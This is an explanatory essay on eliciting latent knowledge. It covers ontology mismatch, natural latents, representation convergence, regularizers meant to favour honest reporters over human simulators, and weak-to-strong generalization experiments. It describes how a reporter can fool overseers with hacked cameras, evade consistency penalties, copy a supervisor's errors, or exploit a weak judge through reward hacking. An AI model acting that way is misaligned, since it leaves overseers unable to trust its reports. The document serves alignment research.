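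In their counterexample, the most predictive model drops the familiar concepts. People who adopt it can forecast the video as well as the predictor does, but they can't use it to tell whether the diamond is still in the room. They can label little beyond what the camera showed, and a reporter that simulates a fooled person gets those labels right too. The human prior offers some protection, since people would find such a model strange, but enough data outweighs any fixed prior, as it did with the huskies.

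The model might also keep the word but change its meaning. A variable named "diamond" might track a certain pattern of light from the pedestal, which both real diamonds and good fakes would produce. Christiano and colleagues think this is just as bad as losing the word, and perhaps worse if nobody notices. People would then confidently label staged pictures as diamonds.

Christiano and colleagues use "ontology identification" to mean finding how a learned model's variables correspond to human concepts, in the special case where the model works by probabilistic inference. Predictors that contain their own learners or planners would raise separate difficulties. In 2021, they couldn't say whether ontology identification made up 50% or 5% of the remaining difficulty of eliciting latent knowledge (ELK).

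### A world made of cells

Christiano and colleagues make the problem precise with the Game of Life, the mathematician John Conway's grid of cells, each alive or dead and each with eight neighbours. At every step, a live cell with two or three live neighbours survives, a dead cell with exactly three comes alive, and all other cells die or stay dead.

The people in this example see only how many cells are alive in each 1,000-by-1,000 square, and they have learned to explain those numbers with a few kinds of object.

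| Object | Live cells | Behaviour | Chance per step that an "active" region produces one |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | Stays still | 5% |
| B | 3 | Moves back and forth | 3% |
| C | 6 to 8 | Flickers | 1% |
| D | 5 | Moves diagonally | 2% |
| E | 13 | Moves along a row or column | 0.1% |

They use "active" for a churning region they can't explain further and "stable" for things that keep still. The predictor has learned the real rules. It assigns a probability to each possible history of the grid, discards the histories that conflict with the counts so far, and forecasts later counts from the rest.

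Suppose imitative generalization gives people the real rules as their *z*. Anyone who adopts them can calculate every later count from a starting grid of cells. But the rules don't include a D. To say how many Es will be in a certain box at step 95, people need to know which arrangement of cells makes an E, and they could forecast the counts without learning that.

The direct translator has a list of each object's cell pattern. To find the probability of a D at a given place and time, it adds up the probabilities of all the histories in which D's pattern appears there. The human simulator converts each history back into counts and works out what a person would infer from them.

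For example, a D is the pattern that enthusiasts call a glider, which has five live cells and moves one cell diagonally every four steps. A pattern called a boat also has five live cells but never moves. A glider can take nearly 4,000 steps to cross a square, and the square's count stays at five until the glider reaches the edge, as it would for a boat. A person watching the count can only weigh the chance of a D against the chance of something "stable". The predictor may have inferred from earlier counts which pattern is there. If so, the direct translator reports the pattern, while the human simulator reports the person's uncertainty.

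*Answering Questions Honestly in the Game of Life*, an earlier version of the example that came out of a week's work with Christiano, shows how this ignorance can be dangerous. The people in it see even less, because each count covers 10 million by 10 million cells. They recognize only gliders, still life and a churning "soup". They have sent out a glider whose path will settle an important question, and they protect the glider with thick walls of still life. An adversary then replaces part of a wall with soup that regulates its own number of live cells. The counts still look like those of still life, so people believe the wall is intact while the adversary reaches through it and moves the glider.

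### Lower, higher and disordered

Cells are a lower-level description than gliders. In the real world, people might think of solid objects and flowing liquids while the predictor models atoms. Christiano and colleagues find this kind of mismatch useful for building examples but don't expect it to be typical. It would be one of the easier kinds to handle, because people could follow how atoms make up a diamond, and developers would have a fair chance of identifying the right translation.

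A predictor could also work at a higher level than people do. It might make long-range forecasts from unfamiliar principles about how ideas spread through a society, without representing what any individual believes or wants. Someone could still translate those principles into statements about individuals, since the predictor has to forecast what individuals say. But that makes it easy to train a human simulator, a reporter that only predicts what people would say.

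Christiano and colleagues worry most, by far, about a disordered mismatch, in which the predictor's variables are neither the parts of familiar things nor summaries of them. The predictor might mix its beliefs about the world with rules of thumb about how to think, or it might reason directly from a tangle of correlations with no levels. They point to large language models, in which researchers recognize some of the internal structure but not a lot of it. They also consider it plausible that such models mostly use human concepts that nobody has located yet.

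This leaves a gap in the argument, because the Game of Life example is exact but shows a mismatch that Christiano and colleagues think is unlikely and relatively easy to deal with. They offer only a few sketches of the kind they fear, partly because people lack the words to describe such a model. The exact example is enough under the rules of the builder–breaker game, but the argument depends mostly on the sketches when it is used as a forecast about real predictors.

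### Would people recognize the right correspondence?

People who could never have discovered a model by doing science may still be able to understand it once they have it. Christiano and colleagues imagine aliens who run our universe as a simulation and give us the code, the computers to run it and a program that draws the results. Humanity might have needed tens of thousands of years to discover that code, but might need only a few years to work out which parts of it correspond to everyday things, because people could watch it run, and the right answer might be obvious once somebody thought of it.

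This reply works in the small Game of Life. Five live cells can be placed in a three-by-three box in 126 ways. Someone who knows the rules and remembers that a D has five cells and moves diagonally can run all 126 and find the 16 that are gliders, one for each of four directions at each of four stages of the glider's cycle. If an object could be any arrangement of 100 trillion cells, the search would be hopeless without clues about where to look.

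Christiano and colleagues want a description of how people would check a proposed correspondence for any model the breaker might produce, not just the hope that people would know the answer when they saw it. Nobody would have to carry out the whole check. If a large team could finish it given plenty of time, developers might be able to turn it into a training signal for the reporter. Without that signal, people would still have a model that predicts very well and no reliable way to question it.

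Christiano's *Answering questions honestly given world-model mismatches* (2021), a forerunner of the ELK report, shows what such a check has to tell apart. Let *s*′ be a state of the world in the AI's model and *s* a state in the human one. The right correspondence, *c*, maps each *s*′ directly to the matching *s*. The wrong one is the human simulator's route through the observations:

*c*\*(*s*′) = P(*s* | *O*(*s*) = *O*′(*s*′)),

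where *O* and *O*′ give what the camera would show in each model. If someone has hacked the camera to show a cat, *c* reports a hacked camera and *c*\* reports a cat.

One possible check is to compare the reports for similar situations. Suppose the hack starts out clumsy, with a visible flicker, and improves slightly on each attempt. Under *c*, the report barely changes from one attempt to the next. Under *c*\*, it jumps from "hacked camera" to "cat" as soon as the flicker disappears. People could reject any correspondence that jumps like this, but they would first need to know which states are similar in the AI's own terms. When several contest entrants proposed a similar test, ARC replied that a predictor might store its picture of the world as a list of sentences. Inserting the word "not" changes such a list very little but reverses its meaning, so the right correspondence would jump too.

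A correct translation can also seem absurd. In *Answering Questions Honestly in the Game of Life*, people know that soup occasionally emits a glider but have never heard of glider guns, patterns that emit one glider after another. An honest report that a billion gliders are about to come out of the soup would seem practically impossible to them. If people choose between correspondences by how believable their reports are, they may reject the right one precisely when the predictor has information they lack.

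Several contest entrants suggested approaching the alien model gradually, by training a series of predictors, each slightly more capable than the last, and adjusting the translator a little each time. The first predictor might be simple enough for honest translation to be the easiest way to answer questions. ARC's counterexample is a predictor that at first forecasts only with gliders, then also with cells, and averages the two results. The cells barely affect the forecasts at first, so the predictor has changed only slightly. But the translator suddenly needs a complete new list of patterns, and simulating a person may be easier whenever the knowledge is in the form of cells.

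Christiano also suggested making the correspondence readable by people. Its output consists of human concepts, so people might judge proposed correspondences much as they judge a proposed *z*. He didn't see how to turn this into an algorithm. The reply from recognition therefore seems strong for mismatches where a concept still has a definite pattern to find, but untested where it doesn't.

### Getting by with a few ordinary concepts

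Perhaps most of the predictor's concepts don't need a translation. Translating the AI's model into human concepts always discards something. For example, if the AI models bacteria and the human doesn't, in human terms Alice is "sick", and sick people behave unpredictably. Christiano first expected this loss to be a severe problem, because tiny machines that no human concept covers might be steering the future. By the time he wrote *Answering questions honestly given world-model mismatches*, he had tentatively decided that it was probably fine, since events people can't understand cause trouble only if they have effects people can understand.

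He gives the example of tiny machines that slightly alter how people's neurons fire, so that people eventually choose to make as many paperclips as possible. Each altered event looks like random noise. But if the AI understands that the events all push towards paperclips, people can find that out too and object without learning what the machines are or how they work.

Christiano and colleagues add that even one trustworthy concept would be useful. If developers had a reporter that answered one kind of question honestly, they could train a general reporter to agree with it.

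This reply reduces the number of concepts that have to survive, but it doesn't show that the remaining ones will. "The wall is intact" is about as ordinary as a concept can be, yet it has no place in the self-regulating soup. "The diamond is in the room" is just as ordinary. Christiano made the same distinction when he set aside the problem of talking about alien concepts and kept working on corrupted observations, where the concept is familiar but the evidence for it is false.

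### A predictor that has to use the human model

Another proposal from the contest would give the predictor a reason to keep its knowledge translatable. ARC describes it roughly as follows:

1. The predictor works on a forecast for a while and reaches some internal state.
2. The reporter translates that state into the human model of the world.
3. A separate AI, which is very good at reasoning within the human model, works out what follows.
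4. The reporter translates the result back, and the predictor uses it to finish the forecast.

If the reporter only simulates a person, the third step gives the predictor nothing new, because the predictor already had to do that reasoning to produce the simulation. An honest description of the room can save the predictor some computation. Training for accurate forecasts with little computation might therefore favour honest translation.

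The counterexample is that honesty may not be the best way to get useful work from the other AI. Suppose that the predictor needs the result of a long calculation. The reporter can describe an imaginary room with a computer running this calculation, and say that what happens next depends on the output. The other AI then does the calculation to predict what happens in the room. The description helps the predictor a great deal but has almost nothing to do with the vault. *Answering Questions Honestly in the Game of Life* raises the same worry about a translator that has to keep the two models' predictions consistent. Such a translator might encode the whole world as a computer inside the human model.

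Training may never find the strange solution this counterexample needs. People might also notice if every report mentioned a computer in the corner, but less conspicuous codes would serve the same purpose. The proposal also can't force the predictor to do its most important reasoning in human terms. If human concepts are poorly suited to predicting what the camera will show, a competitive predictor will reason mostly without them.

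### When a concept is sure to have a counterpart

How much any of this matters depends on whether capable systems really do drift away from human concepts. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, work out when a concept in one mind is guaranteed to have a counterpart in another. They consider two agents, Alice and Bob, who make the same predictions about two observable things, *X*₁ and *X*₂. Each agent also has hidden variables that fully explain why the two observations go together. Alice's variable Λ is a natural latent if it meets two conditions:

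- Mediation: for someone who knows Λ, *X*₁ gives no further information about *X*₂.
- Redundancy: *X*₁ alone is enough to work out Λ, and so is *X*₂ alone.

The temperature of a gas in a closed container comes close. Anyone can estimate it from any reasonably large portion of the gas, and someone who knows the temperature can learn almost nothing more about one portion from the details of another.

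Wentworth and Lorell prove that Alice can be sure Λ is a function of Bob's variables, whatever variables he uses, if and only if Λ is a natural latent. The condition is sufficient because Bob's variables explain everything that *X*₁ and *X*₂ have in common. That includes Λ, which can be worked out from either one alone, so Bob's variables must determine it. The condition is necessary because Bob might use *X*₁ as his hidden variable, and Λ is then a function of his variable only if *X*₁ determines it. The same goes for *X*₂.

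This is a good theoretical reason to expect ordinary objects to survive a change of ontology. A diamond leaves traces in a guard's memory, in the reading on a set of scales and in every part of a picture of it, so a model that explains how those traces are related needs something like the concept of a diamond. Wentworth and Lorell also point out that babies learn words from a few examples, which would be impossible if they didn't already have most of the concepts.

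The theorem holds approximately when its conditions hold approximately, but it measures error as an average, which can hide the cases an overseer cares about. Suppose thieves take the diamond on 1 night in 100, 1 theft in 100 leaves no visible sign, and the same tricks always fool both of the vault's cameras. Looking at either camera reduces the uncertainty about the diamond from about 0.081 bits to an average of about 0.0015 bits. "The diamond is in the room" is therefore very nearly a natural latent, and the theorem guarantees that Bob's variables leave no more than about 0.003 bits of uncertainty about it.

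Bob could meet that guarantee with a single variable for whether the cameras show a diamond. It would be wrong about every hidden theft, but those happen on only 1 night in 10,000 and hardly affect the average. Additional observations that the trick doesn't affect, such as what the thief's buyer sees, would force Bob to have a variable for the real diamond. So the guarantee is strongest where people have many independent ways to check, and weak against a thief who has evaded all of them.

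Wentworth and Lorell also acknowledge that natural latents don't always exist, and that someone still has to work out which words refer to which latents. The theorem assumes that the two agents make the same predictions about the relevant observations. But an overseer and a superhuman predictor disagree about the forecasts that make the predictor superhuman. Imitative generalization could remove that disagreement, but it might replace the concepts that people wanted to translate into.

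### Do networks converge on one picture of the world?

In 2024, Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic representation hypothesis, which holds that as neural networks become more capable, their representations grow more alike, even when one learned from images and another from text. They suggested that the networks are approaching a shared statistical model of reality. If human concepts also belong to that model, the most predictive ontology might not be alien to us.

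To test this, researchers give two networks matching inputs, such as photographs and their captions, and compare how the networks arrange them. One measure counts how many of an input's nearest neighbours in one network are also its nearest neighbours in the other. Another, centered kernel alignment (CKA), compares the overall arrangement.

Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) found in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that larger networks can score higher on such measures for reasons that have nothing to do with the world. If each of *n* inputs has *k* neighbours, two unrelated networks share a fraction *k* ÷ (*n* − 1) of those neighbours by chance, which is about 1% for 1,000 inputs and 10 neighbours. For CKA, chance similarity grows with network width. Researchers also tend to compare every layer of one network with every layer of the other and report the best match. Two 12-layer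 networks allow 144 comparisons and two 48-layer networks allow 2,304, so the deeper pair has many more chances of a lucky match.

To correct the score, they repeatedly shuffle one network's inputs so that they no longer correspond to the other's, recalculate the score each time, and count only similarity beyond what the shuffled data produce. The convergence in overall arrangement then largely disappears. The networks still match in which inputs are neighbours, but not in how far apart those neighbours are.

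Researchers haven't settled what this agreement means. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, argue that the conflicting results come from different criteria for agreement, and that a network's training procedure and objective determine which criteria it reliably meets. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) notes that the contrast between measures of neighbours and measures of overall arrangement is hard to interpret because they differ in scale and in what they compare. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) says that researchers don't agree on what the networks are converging to, and that the result also depends on the inputs chosen for the comparison.

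Some of the agreement may not come from learning. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) compared language models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters and found an average CKA of 0.612 between trained models but 0.864 between models with random parameters. Width inflates CKA, so the exact numbers should be treated with caution. The paper proposes that language models perceive their inputs in a similar way but reason about them differently, much as mammals share the early stages of vision but not the way they plan and act. That would be mildly encouraging for a concept like "diamond", which is close to perception, but less so for the reasoning needed to follow an elaborate theft.

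The most serious objection for an overseer is what philosophers call the disjunction problem. If an internal state is active whenever the camera shows a diamond, it might represent "diamond" or "diamond or convincing fake". *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) argues that the statistical methods behind the Platonic hypothesis can't tell such cases apart, so similar internal structure doesn't prove shared content. The direct translator and the human simulator differ in this same way. A test for this difference would check, in cases where the two disagree, whether a faked diamond's nearest neighbours inside the network are real diamonds or other thefts.

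Most of these comparisons are also between networks, and two networks could share an ontology that people lack. *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025) observes that Huh and colleagues mention agreement with human brains only briefly. If the hypothesis is right and brains share the same representation, larger models and models that handle several kinds of data should match brain activity better. Even a close match would be hard to extrapolate to the vault's predictor, because these networks learned from photographs people took and text people wrote, while the predictor would learn how actions change what a camera records. *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models* (2026) describes convergence among models of that kind as largely unexplored.

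### The words inside a language model

Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, looked for human concepts in a model's reasoning. Their tool, the Jacobian lens, first estimates how a small change in one layer's activity would affect the model's final layer, now and later in the text, averaged over 1,000 prompts. It uses this average to convert the layer's current activity into the form the final layer uses, then applies the model's ordinary last step, which scores every word or word fragment in the vocabulary. The highest-scoring words are the ones the activity generally makes the model more likely to say, even if it never says them.

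The words often describe conclusions that appear in neither the input nor the output. When Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 was counting to five, the lens showed "halfway" and "done". It also revealed a bug in code the model was reading, and a protein's function when the model was given only the raw sequence. When the researchers suppressed this kind of activity, the model still wrote fluently and made many automatic inferences, but it had trouble with more complex reasoning.

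This is better evidence for human concepts than a similarity score, because it identifies the concepts and shows that the model uses them. It also suggests that some models already do a version of what the contest proposal called for, by doing their more deliberate reasoning in terms they could put into words.

But the words cover only a small part of the model's processing. Gurnee and colleagues found that most of the features the model represents lie outside this space, along with a much larger volume of automatic processing. Forecasting a video might be mostly automatic, just as people catch a ball without putting its path into words. The lens also can't show how much of a model is alien, because it always outputs a list of words from the model's vocabulary. A concept that people have no word for would appear as a few loosely related words or not at all. And a disposition to say "diamond"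 may reflect either what is on the pedestal or what a viewer would say is there.

The protein example is the closest of these results to knowledge beyond ordinary human ability, since few people could tell what a protein does from its raw sequence. But the answer was a biological function people had already named. In chess, where networks are far stronger than people, one network's deeper layers matched human concepts less well than its early layers. A more direct experiment would train a model to forecast videos that include camera tampering too subtle for people to notice, then suppress everything the lens can put into words. If the model still forecast the tampered videos correctly, it would be relying on knowledge the lens can't express.

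## Which reporter is learned once the overseer is stronger

Suppose the predictor contains a counterpart to "the diamond is in the room", and a strengthened overseer labels every training question correctly. The direct translator and the simulator of the strengthened overseer then both match every label, so the training procedure's inductive bias determines which one training produces. Christiano and colleagues concluded that better data can't solve the problem unless developers combine it with a bias towards translation.

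They looked for that bias in regularizers, which are penalties that depend on how a reporter works as well as on what it answers. Training then minimizes

label loss + *λ* × penalty,

where *λ* sets how much the penalty matters. If both reporters have a label loss of zero, training favours the one with the lower penalty. The hard part is finding a penalty that is always higher for the simulator.

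### Is the simulator longer or slower?

Developers could penalize complexity when training the reporter. A human simulator has to contain the overseer's whole model of the world, including how its concepts relate to one another, while a translator only needs a rule for finding each concept in the predictor. Developers could increase the translator's advantage by training a separate reporter for one narrow kind of question, such as where diamonds are. The translator would then need only a few rules, but the simulator would still need the whole model to interpret a video.

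Another option is to penalize computation, because the simulator has to work out from the video what the overseer would conclude, whereas the translator can reuse the predictor's inference.

A stronger overseer should increase both the simulator's length and its computing time, because the simulator has more knowledge to store and more explanations to check. The numbers below are invented and could stand for either length or computing time.

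| Reporter | Small predictor | Medium predictor | Huge predictor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct translator | 20 | 200 | 20,000 |
| Simulator of the unaided overseer | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Simulator of the strengthened overseer | 500 | 500 | 500 |

With labels from the unaided overseer, the penalty favours translation only for the small predictor. With the strengthened overseer's labels, the low-penalty simulator no longer fits the data, so the penalty favours translation for the medium predictor too. For the huge predictor, it favours simulation with either set of labels.

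The last column is the breaker's counterexample. The resources the simulator needs depend on the overseer's model, but those the translator needs can grow with the predictor. If the predictor represents the world in terms of fields, a translator might have to identify atoms, then molecules, then solid objects before it can count the people in a room. Christiano and colleagues acknowledge that this example isn't very realistic, and that physics doesn't have endless layers. But they think other mismatches between the two models could have the same effect.

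Their Game of Life example shows why the translator can be longer than the simulator. The translator has to store the cell pattern of every object, so its length grows in proportion to the number of cells. The simulator only needs a description of how each object behaves, which they expect to grow more slowly. If an object had 5 million cells instead of five, people could still describe it as something that moves diagonally. If the overseer had learned the full pattern, the simulator would lose this advantage because it would have to store the pattern too.

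That would take a very large increase in the overseer's knowledge. If the budget for AI assistance grows more slowly than the predictor, the overseer's model will probably fall further behind. Imitative generalization could prevent this, since *z* might be about as large as the predictor. But if *z* also closely resembles the predictor, a simulator might be able to reuse most of it from the predictor and add little of its own.

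The computation penalty is more likely than the complexity penalty to favor the translator, because the computation that the translator saves by reusing the predictor's inference may grow with the predictor. The penalty helps only if the training questions require a lot of inference. The simulator can answer easy questions with little computation, and some questions are too hard for both reporters. For example, if an operator encrypts a message, the predictor probably can't decrypt it, so the translator has nothing to look up. Useful questions are ones that the predictor has already used a lot of computation to answer and that a simulator would have to answer again.

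A stronger overseer could supply more of these. An operator who knows a million vulnerabilities can set a much harder puzzle than one who knows 100. Christiano and colleagues left open whether a clever dataset of this kind could give the translator a large enough advantage.

### Penalties on how the reporter gets its answer

The predicted video is the last thing the predictor computes, so a reporter that depends on it may be a human simulator. Developers could penalize reporters for all the computation needed to produce an answer, including the predictor's. This would favor a translator, which could report a theft as soon as the predictor had computed that it would happen. A simulator would usually need the whole video, because a fake screen in front of the camera might rip after the thief had left and reveal the theft.

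The counterexample is a thief who hacks the camera first and steals the diamond only if nobody will be able to tell. Once the hack succeeds, people are certain to believe the diamond is safe, but the thief might still fail to take it. A reporter can therefore save time by answering "safe" as soon as it establishes either that the diamond will be safe or that people will think so. A stronger overseer would see through more hacks, but the shortcut would still work on the hacks it misses.

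Developers could also penalize a reporter for working with many different predictors. A translator is specific to one predictor, while a simulator works with any predictor that represents the video in the same way. But a simulator could avoid the penalty by checking a few details of the predictor and giving nonsense answers if they don't match the one it was trained with. This check takes little extra code if the predictor is simple to describe, for example because it applies the same physical laws to a vast number of atoms.

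A more promising check compares answers across many situations. In the earlier robbery example, the vault had a 1% chance of stopping the robber and a 1% chance of faking the picture. Suppose people use the same figures for plans with repeated memory reads, because they can see the reads but don't know that reading memory this way helps corrupt the camera. For these plans, the predictor assigns a 49% chance to tampering and a 1% chance to a successful defence, so it predicts that the diamond will look safe about half the time.

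The simulator has to explain the reassuring videos using the overseer's beliefs, which make tampering and a successful defence equally likely. It reports tampering about 25% of the time, a successful defence about 25% of the time, and almost never both. If the two events were independent, both would happen about 6% of the time. The direct translator reports tampering 49% of the time, a successful defence 1% of the time, and both about 0.5% of the time, which is what independence implies. Penalizing the simulator's negative correlation would therefore favour the direct translator.

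If the overseer learned about the memory trick, the correlation would disappear, so this check can expose a simulator only through mistakes the overseer still makes. A bad reporter could also learn to adjust its answers in the opposite direction. This requires predicting which way the overseer is wrong, but a model slightly better than the overseer's might be enough. Christiano and colleagues imagine a model twice the size of the overseer's, which could take far less compute to run than the predictor. They still think some consistency check might give the translator a large advantage.

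One proposal from the Alignment Research Center's contest would reward reporters whose answers differ when the video is the same but the predictor's internal state is different. A simulator can earn this reward by using the internal state as a random seed to choose among stories that fit the video. Another proposal would penalize a reporter if developers could easily adapt it to predict human behaviour. A simulator with scrambled code would avoid this penalty, and it might still be simpler than a translator.

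### Giving people the bad reporter's tricks

Even if regularizers that penalize computation and inconsistency don't fully work, Christiano and colleagues hope the penalties could at least force the best-scoring reporter to do some direct translation internally. The reporter that stops early for a hacked camera, for instance, might translate honestly most of the time and use its shortcut only when the shortcut is faster. If developers knew the shortcuts in advance, they could search for a translator that scores well in combination with them, then use the translator alone.

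People won't know the shortcuts in advance, so the proposal uses imitative generalization to find them. The search scores *z* on how well an AI-assisted person using it performs the reporter's training task, including the penalties, rather than on forecasts of the video. If the best strategy combines translation with shortcuts, *z* should contain both. Afterwards, people use the same *z* to answer as truthfully as they can, leaving out the shortcuts.

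This gives the strengthened overseer a new role. The person already wants to answer honestly, so training only has to make them able to. But Christiano and colleagues put the chance of improving the regularizers enough for this to work at less than 50%. Expressing the translator in a form people can use may also be less efficient than letting a network learn it mixed up with everything else.

### Many reporters and one alarm

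If Christiano and colleagues had a powerful AI and little time to prepare, they would train many reporters and treat a plan as dangerous if any of them reported tampering. A reporter that does well in training but fails later has most likely learned something like human simulation, and a simulator errs by reporting that nothing is wrong. One report of tampering therefore deserves more trust than a majority of reports that all is well. This reasoning fails if training rewards any reporter for raising alarms or merely for differing from the others.

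The reporters would differ in their regularizers and their labels. Developers would label some data very cautiously and get other labels from questions designed to be as hard as possible for a simulator. They would use debate, amplification and recursive reward modelling as much as possible to improve the overseer's understanding. They would also withhold some of the reporters' training data from the predictor, so that it couldn't infer with certainty what the evaluators could notice. Withholding this data matters more as the overseer improves, because a simulator can copy less from a predictor that has no data on the overseer's new abilities.

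Variety only helps if the reporters fail on different plans. Reporters that all simulate the same overseer will fail on the same ones, just as one trick could fool all ten sensors. The alarm will also lead people to reject some safe plans. If each of ten reporters independently raises a false alarm on 2% of safe plans, people will reject about 18% of them. Christiano and colleagues thought these measures could plausibly work for cases like the vault, but would almost certainly fail for large predictors that contain their own planners or learners.

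### Students that outperform their supervisors

Experiments can show which reporter real training tends to produce. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) trained a small language model, the supervisor, on correct answers and had it label new examples. They then trained a larger model from OpenAI's GPT-4 family, the student, on those labels, and compared it with the same large model trained on correct labels. If the supervisor is right 60% of the time, the student 75%, and the model trained on correct labels 90%, the student has recovered half of the gap between the other two.

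Students nearly always did better than their supervisors. Across 22 language datasets, students with very weak supervisors recovered more than 20% of the gap, and the largest students often recovered more than 50%. Students recovered more of the gap when their supervisors were stronger. On chess puzzles, they recovered almost none of it with the weakest supervisors but could recover more than 40% when they were only a little larger than their supervisors. When predicting which ChatGPT answers people would prefer, students usually recovered only about 10%.

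The students still copied some of the errors. If a supervisor is right 70% of the time, a perfectly truthful student agrees with it on 70% of yes-or-no questions. Any agreement above that must come from shared mistakes. Burns and colleagues found that students often agreed with their supervisors noticeably more often than the supervisors were right. When the supervisor was much weaker than the student, the student's accuracy often rose early in training and then fell as it learned the supervisor's mistakes. Burns and colleagues expected plain training on unlimited data to end in perfect imitation of the supervisor.

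Surprisingly, larger students copied fewer of the errors than smaller ones did. A stronger supervisor would make fewer errors, but the student might copy a larger share of them because the two models would be more alike.

Rewarding the student for being confident in its own answers, even when they contradicted the labels, reduced the copying. With the weakest supervisor and the largest student, this raised the typical share of the gap recovered on the language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80%. The reward works like a regularizer, and it did slightly worse than plain training for smaller students. It might also backfire with a reporter whose most confident answers are about what people believe.

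*The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) gives theoretical support for part of this account. It derives limits on the student's errors and concludes that the supervisor needs to be accurate and well calibrated, and that developers should avoid training the student too long on the supervisor's labels.

### Models that lie for Bob

Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, built a test in which a truthful probe and an untruthful one fit the training data equally well. They trained 96 language models, covering 12 datasets, to answer correctly when the name "Alice" appeared in the prompt and to make systematic errors when "Bob" did. In Bob's version of addition, for example, a sum counts as correct if its first digit is one too high.

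They then trained simple probes on the models' internal activity, using only easy questions with Alice's name. On those questions, the correct answer and what the model will say are the same, so a probe could fit the training data by tracking either one. They tested the probes on hard questions with Bob's name, where the two differ. The best kind of probe recovered 75% of the difference between untruthful and truthful performance, and 89% when the test questions weren't harder than the training questions.

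The probes mostly tracked the truth rather than Bob's errors. Probes on the middle layers generalized more predictably than those on later ones, so Mallen and colleagues used the earliest layer that gave nearly the best results in training. This choice resembles the penalty for depending on the end of the predictor's computation, and it is modest evidence that such a penalty helps in practice. But Bob's errors follow simple rules, so imitating him is unlike simulating a well-informed person. The experiment also didn't vary the supervisor's quality, since Alice's labels were always correct.

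Dropping the supervisor's labels didn't solve the problem. One unsupervised method looks for a direction in the model's activity that gives confident answers and assigns a statement and its negation probabilities that add up to about one. It recovered 54% of the difference when it used only Alice's easy questions, but 15% when it used all the questions, including Bob's. For another method, the figure fell from 54% to 36%. These probes had no labelling errors to copy, but Bob's false answers can be as consistent as the true ones.

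Mallen and colleagues also trained a detector on Alice's easy questions to flag unusual activity. Given one hard question from each character, the detector rated Bob's as more unusual about 95% of the time. A detector like this could work alongside a set of reporters, though in this test it might partly have been responding to the change of name from Alice to Bob.

Newer methods use more powerful tools to read a model's activity. *Split Personality Training* (2026) describes methods that train a separate decoder to interpret this activity, but it instead trains an alternate personality inside the model, which has direct access to the model's internal state. More powerful tools might find knowledge that a simple probe misses. They would also have more capacity to simulate an overseer, so developers would need to test them on cases where the overseer is wrong.

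### Changing the strength of the judge

*Improving Weak-to-Strong Generalization with Scalable Oversight and Ensemble Learning* (2024) uses debate to assist a weak supervisor. Two models argue for several rounds over whether an answer to a science question is right. A weak model then reads their final arguments and labels the answer, and a stronger student trains on the labels.

This is close to the situation of a strengthened overseer, but the student's overall accuracy can't show which policy it has learned. A student that perfectly imitates the assisted judge will improve as much as the judge does, without any direct translation. The student's accuracy on the questions the judge still gets wrong is more informative, because a perfect simulator scores zero on those, while a truthful student gets them right whenever it knows the answer.

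*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) varied the judge's strength directly. In reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), an AI judge supplies the reward, so a model can gain by exploiting the judge's mistakes. The researchers weakened the judge by turning off its step-by-step reasoning and limiting its visible response to fewer than 50 words. They compared training with one debater's argument alone, with that argument and an opponent's reply, and with both of these plus a further response from the original debater.

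With the weak judge, each extra turn helped its verdicts stay accurate during training, and the trained model was also more accurate on test questions. With the ordinary judge, preliminary experiments found no benefit from the third turn, because its verdicts already stayed accurate with two. With two turns each, the weak judge's accuracy held up much less well than the ordinary judge's. This suggests that assistance matters most where the supervisor is easiest to exploit. But the experiments measured how well the verdicts matched the truth, which doesn't show whether the trained model had learned to predict the judge's remaining errors.

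### Why a small model is a poor stand-in for a person

A predictor trained on human data will probably be very good at working out what people think and say. Large language models have had no comparable training in imitating small ones, and Burns and colleagues found that the largest student models were the worst at reproducing their supervisors' mistakes. They warn that their results may look too good because a future model could imitate people much more easily than these students imitated their supervisors.

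They tested an extreme version by adding the supervisor's answer to every prompt, so the student only had to repeat it. The table shows the average share of the gap that students recovered.

| | Plain training | With the confidence bonus |
|---|---|---|
| Original tasks | about 20% | about 80% |
| Supervisor's answer in the prompt | 0.2% | 4.6% |

It also matters whether the overseer's errors follow a pattern the student can learn. In another test, the researchers gave the student labels whose errors it could easily reproduce, and it was little more accurate than the labels. When they instead flipped the same number of labels at random, the student was much more accurate than its labels, because the errors had no pattern to learn. A strengthened overseer who makes fewer but more predictable mistakes could therefore be a worse teacher than the error rate suggests.

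Another reason for caution is that language models may have read human answers to similar questions during their original training, which could make their knowledge easier to draw out than knowledge no person has written down. To avoid this, Burns and colleagues used AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, to label photographs for a newer vision model that had trained without any labels. AlexNet was right 56.6% of the time and the newer model 64.2%, which closed 41.5% of the gap between AlexNet's accuracy and the newer model's accuracy when trained on correct labels. So a model's ability to outperform its overseer doesn't depend entirely on having seen human answers, but the newer model had no reason to have learned a model of AlexNet.

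AI assistance might make people harder to imitate, because a predictor's training data may include millions of ordinary people but very few teams of people working with AI. But if developers build the assistants from the predictor, it may already contain much of what a simulator needs to imitate those assistants.

Burns and colleagues suggest checking their results by having schoolchildren supervise the strongest models. Researchers could extend this by giving half of the children AI assistance, then testing each model on the questions its supervisors got wrong. If the models with assisted supervisors repeated a larger share of those mistakes, the better labels would have come with a stronger tendency to simulate the supervisors.
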